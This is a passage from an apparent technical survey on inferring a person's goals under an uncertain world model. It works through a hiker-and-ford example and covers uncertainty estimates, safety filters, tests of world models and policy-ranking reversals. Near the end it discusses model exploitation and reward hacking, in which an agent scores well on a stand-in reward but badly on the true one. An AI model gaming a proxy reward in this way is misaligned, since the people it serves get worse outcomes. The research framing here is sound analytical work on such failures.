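One way to distinguish a dislike of wading from a mistaken belief about the ford is to change the stakes. The effect of the belief grows with the value of reaching the far bank, while the effect of the dislike stays the same. Suppose the far bank becomes worth 20 to the hiker instead of 10, and the agent knows this. If she dislikes wading by 4 and knows that the ford works 90% of the time, she will take the bridge 88% of the time. If she doesn't mind wading but believes the ford works only 50% of the time, she will take the bridge 99.8% of the time. The agent could probably tell the two explanations apart after a few dozen crossings.

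Economists use known goals in the same way. Rawat and Rust describe a 2025 study of professional tennis players. It's reasonable to assume that winning a game is worth 1 to a player and losing it 0. With the reward fixed, and some restrictions on the form of the beliefs, researchers can infer from the directions in which players serve how they think each direction affects their chances of winning. The study attributes the players' suboptimal serving to distorted beliefs. This kind of assumption about rewards is harder to defend for a hiker, who may also care about keeping their boots dry.

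Partial knowledge of beliefs can also be enough. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) surveys models of competing firms and reports a proof that, given a restriction on where a variable enters the model, a firm's beliefs at two values of that variable can determine its other beliefs and its payoffs. The accompanying application found that Burger King's beliefs were biased and that assuming they were unbiased understated the effects of competition. The survey also covers a result by An, Hu and Xiao that recovers beliefs without assuming they are correct, though for people who plan with no fixed end date, it requires their beliefs about at least one part of the state to be accurate.

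Observing the person in several environments helps only if her beliefs in them are known or connected. Cao and colleagues proved that two environments determine the reward, but they assumed that the dynamics behind her choices are known. Observing her at a second river with an unfamiliar ford adds a second unknown belief. If she can see that the ford is perfectly safe, her belief about it is known, so how often she uses it shows how much she dislikes wading. She will use it 98% of the time if she is neutral about wading, and only half the time if she dislikes it by 4.

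The agent can also ask people what they believe. If the hiker says that the ford works about half the time, her choices imply that she neither likes nor dislikes wading. Her answer about the ford is easier to check than an answer about her values, because the agent can compare it with the river. But people may be unable to report the beliefs they act on. The unassisted Lunar Lander players crashed constantly, yet on average they slightly agreed that they intuitively understood the game's physics (4.58 out of 7). People may also misreport their values. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's assessments of their own values can change with the order of the questions, and that people are partly blind to their own biases.

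Recent work on joint inference mostly concerns beliefs about where things are, rather than beliefs about what actions do. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) calculates a joint probability for a person's goal and her changing beliefs, given her actions. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) does something similar for beliefs about the locations of objects. In both, beliefs have to follow from what the person could have observed, which greatly limits the possible explanations of her actions. For example, someone who walks to an empty cupboard may think there are biscuits in it, but not if she has just watched someone take them out.

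The same restriction could apply to beliefs about dynamics. If the agent knows the hiker last saw the river in flood, an outdated belief becomes much more likely than a distaste for wading. An outdated belief becomes less likely if she crossed there yesterday.

*Learning Dynamic Belief Graphs for Theory-of-mind Reasoning* (2026) uses a language model to help infer several interacting beliefs from a person's observations and actions, without any record of what she really believed. This suits realistic settings, where such records rarely exist, but the method selects beliefs by how plausibly they explain her behaviour, and beliefs she never held can explain it as well as those she did. *Identification of Rational Inattention-Additive Random Utility Models* (2026) gives a more exact account for people who have to spend effort on learning about their options. Observers can determine some parts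 of such a person's decision model even if her prior beliefs are wrong and the observers don't know them. One part of her payoffs is much harder to determine, and observers who don't know her beliefs can identify only certain features of it. If they know her payoffs in full, they can work out her beliefs.

The agent can learn what the person believes from all of this, but whether she is mistaken depends on the river. Her belief is also evidence about the river. If the agent extrapolated its 90% estimate from other fords and she has crossed this one for years, it should revise its world model before it tries to correct her.

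## What uncertainty estimates catch and what they miss

Before an agent decides that the hiker is mistaken about the ford, it needs to know how far to trust its own prediction of 90%, which might be based on a thousand recorded crossings or none. Engineers therefore add an estimate of how wrong the prediction might be. These estimates are good at detecting a lack of data but much worse at detecting mistakes that the data support.

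### How the estimates work

An *ensemble* is a group of models that engineers train separately on the same data, usually from different random starting points. If the models disagree about what an action will do, the data probably don't settle the question. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard measure. With M models predicting next states f₁ to f_M, whose average is μ, the disagreement is

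u(s,a) = (1/M) Σ ‖f_m(s,a) − μ(s,a)‖²

To make a planner cautious, engineers subtract a multiple of this from the reward:

r̃(s,a) = r(s,a) − λu(s,a)

Suppose five models put the ford's chance of success at 30%, 50%, 60%, 70% and 90%. Their average is 60% and u is 0.04, which corresponds to a typical deviation of 20 percentage points.

A single model can also predict the variance of the outcome, which is p(1 − p) for a crossing that succeeds with probability p. This averages 0.20 over the five models and is their estimate of the river's ordinary randomness. Adding the disagreement of 0.04, which is epistemic uncertainty, gives 0.24, the variance of a crossing that succeeds 60% of the time.

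A model is *calibrated* if its predicted probabilities match how often things happen, so that about 70% of the crossings it rates at 70% succeed. Because calibration is an average, it can hide the errors that matter for goal inference. If crossings succeed 50% of the time at half of the fords rated at 70%, and 90% of the time at the other half, the model is perfectly calibrated. But if success is worth 10 more than failure, the agent will infer that hikers dislike wading by 2 at the first kind of ford and enjoy it by 2 at the second.

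*Conformal prediction* uses past errors to draw a region around each new prediction. Engineers record how far off each past prediction was, find the distance that covers, say, 90% of those errors, and use it as the region's radius. If new cases resemble the recorded ones, the region contains the true outcome about 90% of the time, however bad the model is, because a bad model gets a large region. This coverage is also an average. If the hiker fords once in 150 crossings, the region could miss on every fording and still cover 99% of her crossings.

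### Errors that make the models disagree

Ensembles work best when the problem is sparse data. *Robust Regularized Policy Iteration under Transition Uncertainty* (2026) explains that ensemble members extrapolate differently where data are sparse, and that their predictions converge where coverage is good.

Li and colleagues successfully estimated uncertainty in a learned model of a four-legged robot by attaching five separate prediction heads to one shared network. Once the model was running on its own predictions, disagreement among the heads closely followed the growing error, while the predicted variance stayed low because the robot's motion is nearly deterministic.

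They then trained walking policies in the model with different penalty strengths (λ). With λ at 0.5 or below, the policies earned high rewards in the model but often collided with things or failed to walk under the real dynamics. With λ at 2 or above, they were too cautious. A penalty's usefulness also depends on the accuracy of the uncertainty estimate it uses. *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) notes that inaccurate estimates often make performance worse.

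Errors in an inferred goal scale with the stakes, so the same disagreement between models can matter a lot or hardly at all. The five models above differ by about 0.2 in their estimates of the ford's chance of success. This makes the hiker's inferred taste for wading uncertain by about 2 if the far bank is worth 10, but by only 0.02 if it is worth 0.1.

### Errors that all the models share

The members of an ensemble learn from the same records, so they can all make the same mistake. If people mostly recorded fords they were willing to use, every member may overrate the fords people avoided. RENEW collects human labels where its models disagree most, so it would rarely collect one for such a ford. Wang and colleagues warn of a similar "common-mode failure" in systems whose predictor and evaluator share data and internal representations.

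In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) trained a world model on 1,500 drives of a simulated car, then added a slippery patch where the car moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. The ensemble's disagreement barely changed when the car entered the patch, and it stayed below the alarm threshold until the car hit an obstacle. A map of the disagreement across positions and headings showed no noticeable difference between the patch and the rest of the floor. Because the car's positions and actions were familiar from training, the models agreed on incorrect predictions of what would happen next.

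The gap between the predicted and observed states, by contrast, rose sharply as soon as the car reached the patch.

Disagreement can also fall during a rollout while the error keeps growing. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) examines the latent model behind Dreamer, a widely used reinforcement learning system, on four simulated control tasks, using an ensemble of five predictors and rollouts of 50 steps. When a rollout began in an unfamiliar state, disagreement started high but soon fell to the level for familiar states, while the predicted body positions kept drifting further from the true ones.

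The proposed explanation is that the model pulls its rollouts towards situations well represented in its training data. The evidence for the pull itself is qualitative, from plots of the model's internal states. In an ensemble that predicted joint positions and speeds directly, predictions instead became unstable and disagreement stayed high.

In Ana's case, a rollout might wrongly put her in the middle of the river and then, a step later, back on the path. From there every model predicts the same route, because the data cover the path well. An agent that checks only the later steps would find no sign of the error.

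Berger and colleagues also found that the model consistently predicted too much reward on its own rollouts. They suspect this is because the data come from a policy that had learned to do well, so the situations familiar to the model tend to be the rewarding ones. If the same bias made an option that a person avoided look too good, an agent using IRL would wrongly infer that the person dislikes it.

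### Measuring the error instead

Cao and Bansal use observed prediction error to improve a *safety filter*, which checks each action a robot's controller proposes and replaces it with a safer one if the predicted result looks too dangerous. After every step, the filter measures the distance between the predicted state and the state inferred from the camera. It uses these distances to set a radius around the next prediction, then judges the proposed action by the most dangerous state it finds within that radius.

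The radius comes from *adaptive conformal inference*, a 2021 method for conditions that change over time. At each step, the radius is the distance that covers a fraction 1 − α_t of the errors so far, and α_t then changes:

α_{t+1} = α_t + η(α − miss_t)

Here miss_t is 1 if the latest error exceeded the radius and 0 otherwise, α is the target rate of misses, and η sets how fast α_t adjusts. In the robot-arm experiments, α was 0.2 and η was 0.05. A miss then lowers α_t by 0.04, which tends to widen the radius, and a hit raises it by 0.01, so the two balance when one step in five is a miss.

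For any sequence of errors, the update guarantees that the share of misses over T steps differs from α by at most (max(α, 1 − α) + η)/(ηT), or 17/T with these settings. Cao and Bansal also cap the radius to keep the search from considering states that correspond to nothing real. The cap weakens the guarantee and makes it depend on new runs resembling the ones used to choose the cap. In the simulated arm experiments, the guarantee was that, with 95% probability, the share of misses would be at most 30% plus 17/T. This is quite loose, since it allows 47% after 100 steps. The guarantee also covers only prediction errors, and Cao and Bansal acknowledge that their filter has no formal guarantee of safety.

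The filter steered the car away from the obstacle. In simulation, a robot arm had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. When the model made only its ordinary errors, the filter had the fewest failures and about the same success rate as the other filters. When Cao and Bansal changed the model's time step or delayed the camera images, it had the highest success rate. UNISafe, which relies on ensemble disagreement, had fewer failures under these changes, but mainly because it flagged so many states as unfamiliar that the arm often stalled.

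A test on a real arm replayed recorded attempts to tip a tomato from a dustpan into a bin, over 480 runs. When the arm jerked the tomato out of the pan, the ensemble flagged the action as unusual, and both UNISafe and the new filter prevented most of the damage that the other filters allowed. When the images were ten steps old, about two thirds of a second, each image still looked normal, and the best of the other filters rescued half as many failing attempts as the new one.

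Cao and Bansal tested their method only on safety filtering. Using it for goal inference would raise a further problem, because an agent can observe its prediction errors only for actions that someone takes. When the hiker crosses by the bridge, the agent can check its prediction about the bridge, but it can't check what would have happened at the ford, which also affects her choice.

### Inferring a reward under a penalty

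Some IRL methods do build in the world model's uncertainty. Besides their bounds on the likelihood, Zeng and colleagues present an algorithm called Offline ML-IRL (for "maximum likelihood"), which works as follows:

1. Train an ensemble of world models on recorded transitions, and use it to calculate a penalty U(s,a), which is zero or negative.
2. Guess a reward r, and improve a simulated person's policy in the learned world for r + U plus the usual entropy bonus.
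3. Compare a real demonstration with a simulated one, and raise the reward for whatever the real expert does more.
4. Repeat the last two steps.

Zeng and colleagues give this example of a penalty:

U(s,a) = −max ‖Σ_i(s,a)‖

where Σ_i is the covariance that the i-th model predicts for the next state. This formula uses predicted variance and not disagreement, so it would penalise a chancy ford even if the agent had watched thousands of people use it. They took the exact choice of penalty and its strength from earlier work that had tuned these settings.

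They tested the method in MuJoCo on three simulated robots, with policies trained on the true reward serving as experts. The data for the world model came from D4RL, a public collection of recordings. The "medium" data come from a half-trained policy, the "medium-replay" data are everything a policy experienced while learning, and the "medium-expert" data include recordings of an expert. On HalfCheetah, where the experts scored about 12,100 to 12,200, the learned policies scored:

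| Data for the world model | 1 demonstration | 5 demonstrations | 10 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 7,690 | 7,641 | 7,706 |
| Medium-replay | 9,313 | 9,237 | 9,383 |
| Medium-expert | 10,812 | 11,231 | 11,276 |

Ten times as many demonstrations made almost no difference, while better data for the world model raised the score by 40% or more, so the agent was limited by its knowledge of the world rather than of what the expert did.

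With five demonstrations, Offline ML-IRL beat all three competing methods in six of the nine combinations of robot and dataset. The three exceptions were all on the hopping robot. On that robot's medium dataset it came last, scoring 2,453 against 3,073 for ValueDICE, an imitation method that uses no world model. With ten demonstrations, it came last on two of the hopping robot's three datasets. In these cases, the learned world model seems to have done more harm than good, even with the penalty.

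Zeng and colleagues also tested whether the inferred reward could be reused. They took the reward learned from the medium-expert data, used it to score every transition in the medium-replay data, and trained a new policy on the scored data. This policy performed about as well as one trained by running the whole method on the medium-replay data. This is encouraging, but both datasets describe the same robot under the same physics, so the test doesn't show whether the reward would still work if the dynamics changed, which is when errors in the world model and the reward stop cancelling out.

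### Whose caution is it?

An uncertainty penalty makes sense for planning because it counteracts model exploitation. In IRL, however, the penalty is part of the assumed explanation of the *person's* behaviour. Zeng and colleagues describe their model of the expert's policy as conservative, meaning they assume the expert avoids whatever the agent is unsure about.

If the person has no such caution, the reward has to make up for it. With an unrestricted reward, the earlier formula gains one term:

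R̂(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ Σ (P − P̂)(s'|s,a) V(s') − U(s,a)

Since U is negative, the last term is positive. The agent assumes that the person shares its caution, so when it sees her act without caution, it concludes that she likes the things it is unsure about.

Suppose the agent applies a penalty of 4 to the ford and none to the bridge. The hiker is actually indifferent to wading, and attempts to cross at the ford succeed half the time.

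| Agent's model of the ford | Inferred taste without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Works 90% of the time | −4 | 0 |
| Works 50% of the time | 0 | +4 |
| Works 10% of the time | +4 | +8 |

In the first row, the penalty happens to equal the amount by which the model overrates the ford, so the agent infers the right answer. In the second row, the model was right, and the penalty makes the agent wrongly infer that the hiker loves wading. If engineers later become confident in the model and remove the penalty, the agent will value the ford at 4 + 5 = 9 and the bridge at 6, and will send her through the water, although the bridge is better for her by 1.

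Subtracting the penalty from the last column always gives the middle column. With an unrestricted reward, the penalty therefore provides no information about the person and only changes how the agent divides the same total between her tastes and its own caution. With a restricted reward, the penalty can change which reward fits best, which can make the agent's estimate of her tastes better or worse.

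Sometimes the assumption is reasonable. A visitor who has never seen the river may be as unsure about the ford as the agent is, and may avoid it for that reason, but someone who has crossed there for years is less unsure about it than the agent.

Engineers can keep the two kinds of caution apart by applying the penalty only when the agent acts. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example in a small grid world with one tile whose reward is unknown. The method first infers a range of possible rewards. An agent that plans with the average reward walks over the tile, because that route is worth 8.0 and the detour 5.2. Subtracting two standard deviations lowers the value of the route over the tile to 2.7, so the agent takes the detour. The agent is cautious, but the inferred reward does not imply that the demonstrator was. The example assumes that the dynamics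 are known, so the only uncertainty is about the reward.

### One goal for each plausible model

When the dynamics are uncertain too, the agent can infer a separate reward under each plausible world model and weight it by how probable that model is:

p(R | data) = Σ p(P_k | data) · p(R | data, P_k)

Suppose the agent has two candidate models of the ford and considers them equally likely:

| | Inferred taste for wading | Value of the ford now | Value if stepping stones make it safe |
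|---|---|---|---|
| Ford works 50% of the time | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Ford works 90% of the time | −4 | 5 | 6 |

With the second model alone, the agent would report a taste close to −4. With both models, it is left with two possible values, one near −4 and one near 0, and watching more choices doesn't bring them closer together. The average, −2, is a poor summary because neither model gives an estimate near it.

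The agent has to keep each reward paired with the model that produced it. Under both pairs in the table, the ford is worth 5 and the bridge 6, so the hiker should take the bridge today. If the agent mixed up the pairs, it might combine a taste of 0 with the 90% model and value the ford at 9, or combine a taste of −4 with the 50% model and value it at 1. It would then seem very uncertain about which route the hiker should take, even though the bridge is better under both original pairs.

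The pairs can also guide decisions after the world changes. Once the ford is safe, it is better than the bridge by 4 under one pair and equally good under the other, so it is at least as good as the bridge under both.

Outcomes change the weights. If two of the first five fordings fail, the 50% model becomes about four times as likely as the 90% model. An agent can also look for situations that separate the candidates, such as a crossing whose safety nobody doubts. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes a similar method, in which each new demonstration is requested under the dynamics expected to reveal the most about the reward.

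### Methods that carry the uncertainty through

*Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Abate and colleagues, 2024) gives an algorithm for this calculation in small, discrete worlds. It proposes a set of Q values and a table of transition probabilities, then computes the one reward consistent with both. It accepts or rejects all three together, according to how well they explain the person's choices and the recorded outcomes. The algorithm appears in an appendix, and the main experiments used either known dynamics or a single estimate from the data. The algorithm also assumes the person knows the true dynamics. Wei and colleagues also define a joint distribution, over rewards and the expert's believed dynamics, but their experiments estimate a single best pair.

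On a grid of nine squares, Bajgar and colleagues compared their method with AVRIL, a faster one that uses a single estimate of the Q values and ignores the uncertainty in it. AVRIL's ranges for some of the rewards were much too narrow, and the true rewards for both the goal and a dangerous square fell far outside them. A method that relies on a single world model could become overconfident in the same way. However, Bajgar and colleagues' more careful method took between 2 and 19 hours on three standard control tasks, while AVRIL took a few minutes.

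In *Offline Inverse RL*, Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024) compute two sets of rewards instead of assigning probabilities. The smaller set contains the rewards that fit the person's behaviour under *every* transition function consistent with the data, and the larger contains those that fit under *at least one*. The true set of fitting rewards always lies between them. Their algorithm, PIRLO, accounts for having only finite data, and the two sets it returns still enclose the true one with high probability.

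Suppose the hiker always makes the best choice and always takes the bridge, so the ford's chance of success could be anything from 0 to 100%. The larger set then contains every taste for wading up to +6, and the smaller set contains only tastes of −4 or below. At the true chance of 50%, her choices fit any taste up to +1. Her real taste is zero, which is in the larger set but not the smaller, so every reward in the smaller set is wrong about what she wants. The smaller set is still useful for imitating her, because every reward in it makes the bridge the best choice whatever the river is like.

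The most developed recent work comes from statistics. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2025) derives confidence intervals for quantities that depend on an inferred reward, such as how much a new policy would be worth to the person. The intervals account for error in both the estimated behaviour and the estimated transitions, because the estimator includes a correction for each.

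The second correction can be large. After about 100 crossings, the hiker's choices alone give her inferred taste a standard error of 0.23, and the ford's estimated success rate contributes a standard error of about 1. Including both sources makes the confidence interval more than four times as wide as one based only on the error from her choices.

These intervals depend on strong assumptions. The person must follow the maximum causal entropy model and know the real dynamics, and every action must have at least some minimum probability in every state. A ford that nobody uses violates the last condition. Van der Laan and colleagues also show that the logarithm of the person's action probabilities can replace the true reward when comparing two policies in the same world. If the transition function changes, this substitution generally fails, and the agent needs further assumptions about the reward.

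Methods already exist for planning with many candidate models. *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (2026) trains a pool of 100 dynamics models and maintains a probability for each, but it plans for a given reward. Using such a pool for IRL would mean inferring a reward under each model, which takes a lot of computation but is straightforward to run in parallel.

### When every candidate agrees on the wrong goal

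Suppose all the candidate models were trained on the same unrepresentative fords and estimate this ford's chance of success at 88% to 92%. The inferred tastes then range from −3.8 to −4.2. The agent reports this narrow range after considering every model it has, but the true value is zero.

The methods above share this weakness to different degrees. Bajgar and colleagues' algorithm can consider any transition table its prior allows, so with a broad prior it would remain unsure about a ford with few recorded crossings. Lazzati and colleagues' larger set makes no assumption about actions that nobody has tried. But both methods treat the recorded transitions as evidence about the present river. If a flood has since deepened the ford, more old data will make both more confident in the wrong success rate, just as the ensemble remained confident on the slippery patch.

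## Tests of the world model and of the inferred goal

An uncertainty estimate comes from the models, so it can't reveal a mistake they all share. Finding such a mistake requires comparing the models with something outside them, such as a recorded crossing, a trial or the hiker's own answer. The easiest comparisons need only old recordings and the most informative need a person's cooperation, but none detects every wrong goal.

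### Recorded behaviour

Engineers usually hold out part of the recorded data from training and test how well the model predicts each next state from the real state before it. This one-step test finds large errors in common situations. For example, a hiker who tries to ford 27% of the time will make about 27 attempts in 100 held-out crossings, and about half of them will fail. A model that puts the ford's success rate at 90% would predict only about three failures.

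Small errors are easier to dismiss. On the line of 30 stones, the model overrates each step by only two percentage points. About 300 recorded steps are enough to detect this error. Most engineers would be happy with a model that accurate, but it would still lead the agent to infer a distaste of 3.4 for setting out.

A multi-step test compares the model's rollouts with recorded trajectories at each step. For the 30 stones, the model predicts that 74% of hikers get across, but only 40% do. About ten recorded attempts would reveal a gap that wide. The test has to extend to the consequences people weigh when they choose, because the model's predictions still look fine at the fifth stone.

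Both tests miss wrong goals when the inference depends on options people avoided. If hikers ford a river in one of every 150 crossings, a test set of 150 crossings will contain about one fording, which is too few to show whether fording succeeds 50% or 90% of the time.

### Actions people did not take

To test the model on those options, engineers have to change the action and check the new prediction, as *From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation* (2026) recommends. The easy version of this test checks only whether the prediction responds sensibly to the action. *World-in-World* (2025) shows that some video models given only "forward" commands drift or hallucinate instead of producing pure forward motion. This check needs no recording of the correct outcome, and a similar one would expose a model that predicts the same street scene whichever way Ana turns. The faulty model of the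 ford would pass, because it distinguishes wading from walking to the bridge and is wrong only about the odds.

Checking the odds requires knowing what the other action would have led to. In their survey of world-model safety, Wang and colleagues note that most datasets contain only what happened, and that every substitute for the missing outcome has a weakness. A simulator may share the model's mistakes, estimates from recorded data need causal assumptions and some examples of the action, and physical trials may be dangerous.

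Where a trial is safe, it can test the model with far fewer crossings than passive observation. Suppose volunteers about as capable as the hiker make ten attempts to wade across, and engineers reject the 90% model if three or more fail. The engineers have a 95% chance of rejecting the model if attempts actually succeed half the time, and a 7% chance of rejecting it by mistake if it is right. Observing ten fordings by people who ford once in 150 crossings would take about 1,500 crossings.

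Trials can't detect a goal that is wrong because the hiker herself is mistaken about the ford, since the agent's model then passes.

### Backward and forward again

An agent that reconstructs the past can check whether its reconstruction leads back to the present. It runs the inverse policy and the backward model from the observed state, then replays the reconstructed actions through the forward model and compares the result with the observed state. Wang and colleagues include cycle checks among the tests they think world models need, but give little detail.

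In the earlier example, Ana stands still on the bridge, and a biased backward model puts her ten metres upstream after ten steps. An accurate forward model leaves her there, so the loop ends ten metres from the bridge and reveals the error. But if the position sensor drifts, so that people standing still seem to move a metre downstream at every step, the forward model learns to move Ana downstream and the backward model learns to move her upstream. The loop then returns her exactly to the bridge, and the test fails to detect that her inferred preference for being downstream is false.

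The loop is also a poor check on probabilities. If the forward model predicts that the hiker reaches the far bank and the backward model traces her back to the near one, the loop closes whether fording the river succeeds 50% or 90% of the time.

### Accurate models that plan badly

These tests all score predictions, but the agent uses predictions to compare options, and a model can be good at predicting and bad at comparing options, or the reverse. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) named this problem in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. Engineers train a model to assign high probability to the recorded transitions, then use it to earn reward, and improving the first does not guarantee improving the second.

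"Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning" trained 1,000 models of a cart balancing a pole and 2,400 of the HalfCheetah robot, and compared each model's likelihood score with the reward a planner earned using it. Better scores on recordings of expert performance tended to go with higher rewards, though with a lot of scatter. There was no clear trend for scores on data covering the whole range of states.

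They also searched for a model that had a high likelihood score but earned a low reward. Starting from a cart model that earned a reward of 176, they altered only its last layer, which holds about 1% of the parameters. The reward fell to 98 while the likelihood improved slightly. A good likelihood score therefore cannot rule out such models, though this deliberate attack doesn't show how often ordinary training produces them.

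The later survey *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) calls the relationship between model learning and policy optimisation highly nuanced. It cites evidence that extra model accuracy brings diminishing returns. It also cites a theoretical argument for one-step training, which is that, from a Bayesian point of view, one-step transitions contain everything planning needs.

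One reason for the mismatch is that some errors are in parts of the state that don't matter to the task. Wang, Fan and Huang (2026), in *Not All Errors Matter*, isolated this effect in a small grid where an agent has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Twelve numbers describe the state, but only six affect the task, and the rest describe distractions such as a blinking light. They made 48 models by adding controlled noise to the true dynamics and trained seven more from data. Across all 55, the rank correlation between total error and planning success was −0.25, compared with −0.84 when they counted only errors in the six relevant numbers. Two models whose total errors differed by 1% succeeded 97% and 37% of the time.

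The strong correlation comes mostly from the artificial noise. Neither measure reliably ranked the seven trained models. A separate model learned only from random movement, which rarely includes picking up a key, so it predicted that picking up the key would not work. Its planner never reached the goal, although its total error matched that of noisy models that succeeded 97% of the time.

Which details are relevant also depends on the task. In a second version, a colour that had been decorative determined which of two goals was safe. A model with a noisy colour, which had done no harm before, now succeeded only 82% of the time. This complicates goal inference, because the agent has to choose its test before it knows the goal. If Ana cares most about traffic noise, a model that predicts it badly could still pass a test designed around punctuality.

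### Testing whether the decision changes

The safety survey by Wang and colleagues proposes testing the decision directly. For a given state and set of plans, let G(M) be the list of decision-relevant facts that a model M implies, such as which plans are feasible, which are safest and which one the planner selects. The *decision-critical error* between a model and a reference is then

DCE(M, M') = 1 if G(M) ≠ G(M'), and 0 otherwise

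This shows whether the decision changes, but not how much the change matters. The survey also recommends measuring *selection regret*, which is the reference value of the best plan minus the reference value of the plan the model selected. It recommends using an independent simulator or a controlled trial as the reference, but found no established protocol of this kind.

The ford shows what happens to this test when the reward is inferred:

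| Reward used in the test | Flawed model (ford works 90%) | Correct model (ford works 50%) | Does the decision change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| True (neutral about wading) | ford 9, bridge 6 | ford 5, bridge 6 | yes, with a regret of 1 |
| Inferred (dislikes wading by 4) | ford 5, bridge 6 | ford 1, bridge 6 | no |

The test would expose the world model's error if engineers had the hiker's true reward. They have only the inferred reward, which already contains that error, so the agent picks the bridge under either model and the faulty model passes.

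Other tests compare success rates over whole tasks. *ProWorld* (2026) used a video world model to predict how often robot policies would succeed on real tasks. Over 12 combinations of policy and task, the model's predictions correlated with the real success rates at 0.95, compared with 0.67 and 0.33 for two other models. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) computed a "plannable range" for each task without running the planner in the environment. The range correctly predicted whether planning would succeed or fail on seven of eight further tasks.

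Such results support using world models to choose policies, but inferring a goal depends on the size of differences as well as their order. The line fitted to ProWorld's results puts the predicted success rate at 0.82 times the real one plus about 10.5 percentage points. If a model of the river erred in the same way, it would predict a 27% success rate for a ford that works 20% of the time and 93% for a bridge that always works. It would rank them correctly but shrink the gap from 80 points to 66. If success is worth 10 more than failure, the agent would infer that a neutral hiker dislikes the ford by 1.4 relative to the bridge.

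### Reversed rankings

A more demanding standard is that the model should never reverse the order of two policies. Bhamidipaty, Whitammer and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, use this to define model exploitation. Let J(π) be the expected total reward of a policy π. A true transition function T and a learned one T̂ are *exploitable* if there are two policies π and π' such that

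J_T(π) > J_T(π') and J_T̂(π') > J_T̂(π)

An agent that trusts the model would then switch from π to π' and be worse off in reality.

Reversals are very hard to avoid, even with small errors. Suppose the hiker has to cross two rivers. At the first, the ford is worth 1 less than the bridge, but the model overestimates the chance of fording successfully by five percentage points and so puts the difference at only 0.5. At the second, the ford is worth 2 more than the bridge, as the model correctly estimates. One policy always takes the bridge. Another takes the ford 30% of the time at the first river and 10% of the time at the second. In reality, the second policy loses 0.3 at the first river and gains 0.2 at the second, so it is worse by 0.1. In the model, it loses only 0.15 at the first river and still gains 0.2 at the second, so it appears better by 0.05.

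The general proof uses the same idea. At each policy, it compares the direction of change in the action probabilities that raises expected reward fastest in reality with the direction that raises it fastest in the model. If the two directions differ anywhere, some small change improves one value and worsens the other, which gives a reversed pair. If they are the same everywhere, the real world and the model rank all policies identically. So unless every policy is equally good in the world or in the model, a model that does not reproduce the true ranking exactly is exploitable on any set of policies that leaves room for small changes in every direction. Limiting the agent to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies doesn't prevent this.

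The theorem need not apply to a short list of fixed policies. If the hiker's only options are to always ford or always take the bridge at the first river, an error of five points causes no reversal. Bhamidipaty and colleagues leave open which conditions guarantee that a finite set of policies has an imperfect but useful model that causes no reversals.

They also link exploitation to *reward hacking*, in which an agent does well on a stand-in reward and badly on the true one. For the reversed pair, a new reward R' assigns each state and action the number of times π' visits it in the real world minus the number of times π does. The worse policy π' always scores higher under R', because its lead over π is a sum of squares. A wrong model with the right reward can therefore lead to the same bad choice between two policies as the right model with a wrong reward. The converse fails, since some wrong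 rewards lead to choices that no error in the transitions could explain.

### The safe horizon

The reversal at the two rivers is too small to worry about, so Bhamidipaty and colleagues also define a version with a tolerance ε. A reversal then counts only if the real world and the model each prefer their own policy by more than ε. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let δ be the largest share of probability that the model puts in the wrong place for any state and action. No reversal larger than ε is possible as long as the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) is at most

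H(ε, δ) = ½ [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)]

The proof uses the tight form of the simulation lemma. If ε = 1, which is the most reward available in a single step, and δ = 0.01, the square root is 20 and the safe horizon is 11 steps. Other combinations give:

| Probability misplaced | ε = 0.1 | ε = 1 | ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6 | 4.2 | 16.5 |
| 1% | 3.7 | 11 | 37.4 |
| 0.1% | 10.6 | 32.6 | 105.6 |

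A simpler and slightly stricter rule is to keep the horizon below √(ε/δ). Doubling the horizon then requires a model with a quarter of the error. Ana's 25-minute walk takes 50 half-minute steps. With an effective horizon of 50 and ε = 1, the model can misplace only about 0.04% of the probability.

No tighter bound holds in general, because a two-state example reaches this one exactly, but reversals may be much smaller in typical cases. Bhamidipaty and colleagues compared the bound with the largest actual reversal in small random worlds with an effective horizon of 10. One model misplaced up to 81% of the probability, and its largest reversal was 0.66, where the bound allowed 8.79. Another misplaced up to 64% and had a reversal of 4.35. Since the less accurate model had the smaller reversal, the bound guarantees a maximum but is a poor estimate of the actual reversal.

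### When the reward is inferred too

The definition and the safe horizon both assume that the agent has the right reward. If the agent inferred its reward with the flawed model, the errors in the model and the reward can cancel, so the best policy in the model is also the best in the real world.

The cancellation does not extend to the ranking of worse policies. Suppose the hiker fords the river and then makes a mistake on the far bank that loses her 3 points. She reaches the far bank only half the time, so the average loss is 1.5. In the agent's model she reaches it 90% of the time, so the average loss is 2.7. If forgetting her lunch before she sets out loses her 2 points, the far-bank mistake is less serious than that, but the agent thinks it is more serious. An agent that can't carry out the best policy and has to choose between second-best ones may therefore choose wrongly, even though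 both its errors are still in place.

Correcting the model after inferring the reward leaves the error in the reward. With δ = 0.01 and an effective horizon of 11, the reward that reproduces the person's Q values can be off by up to 0.1 per step, or 1.1 over the horizon. With the true reward, the flawed model could misjudge a policy by at most 1, so correcting the model while keeping the inferred reward doesn't lower the guaranteed limit on the error.

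The inferred reward can also cover a much wider range than the true one, as with the bus passenger whose inferred rewards ran from −5,000 to 5,200. The theorem's tolerance is a fraction of the inferred range, so a reversal that is small on that scale could be very large on the person's own.

### Trying the goal somewhere else

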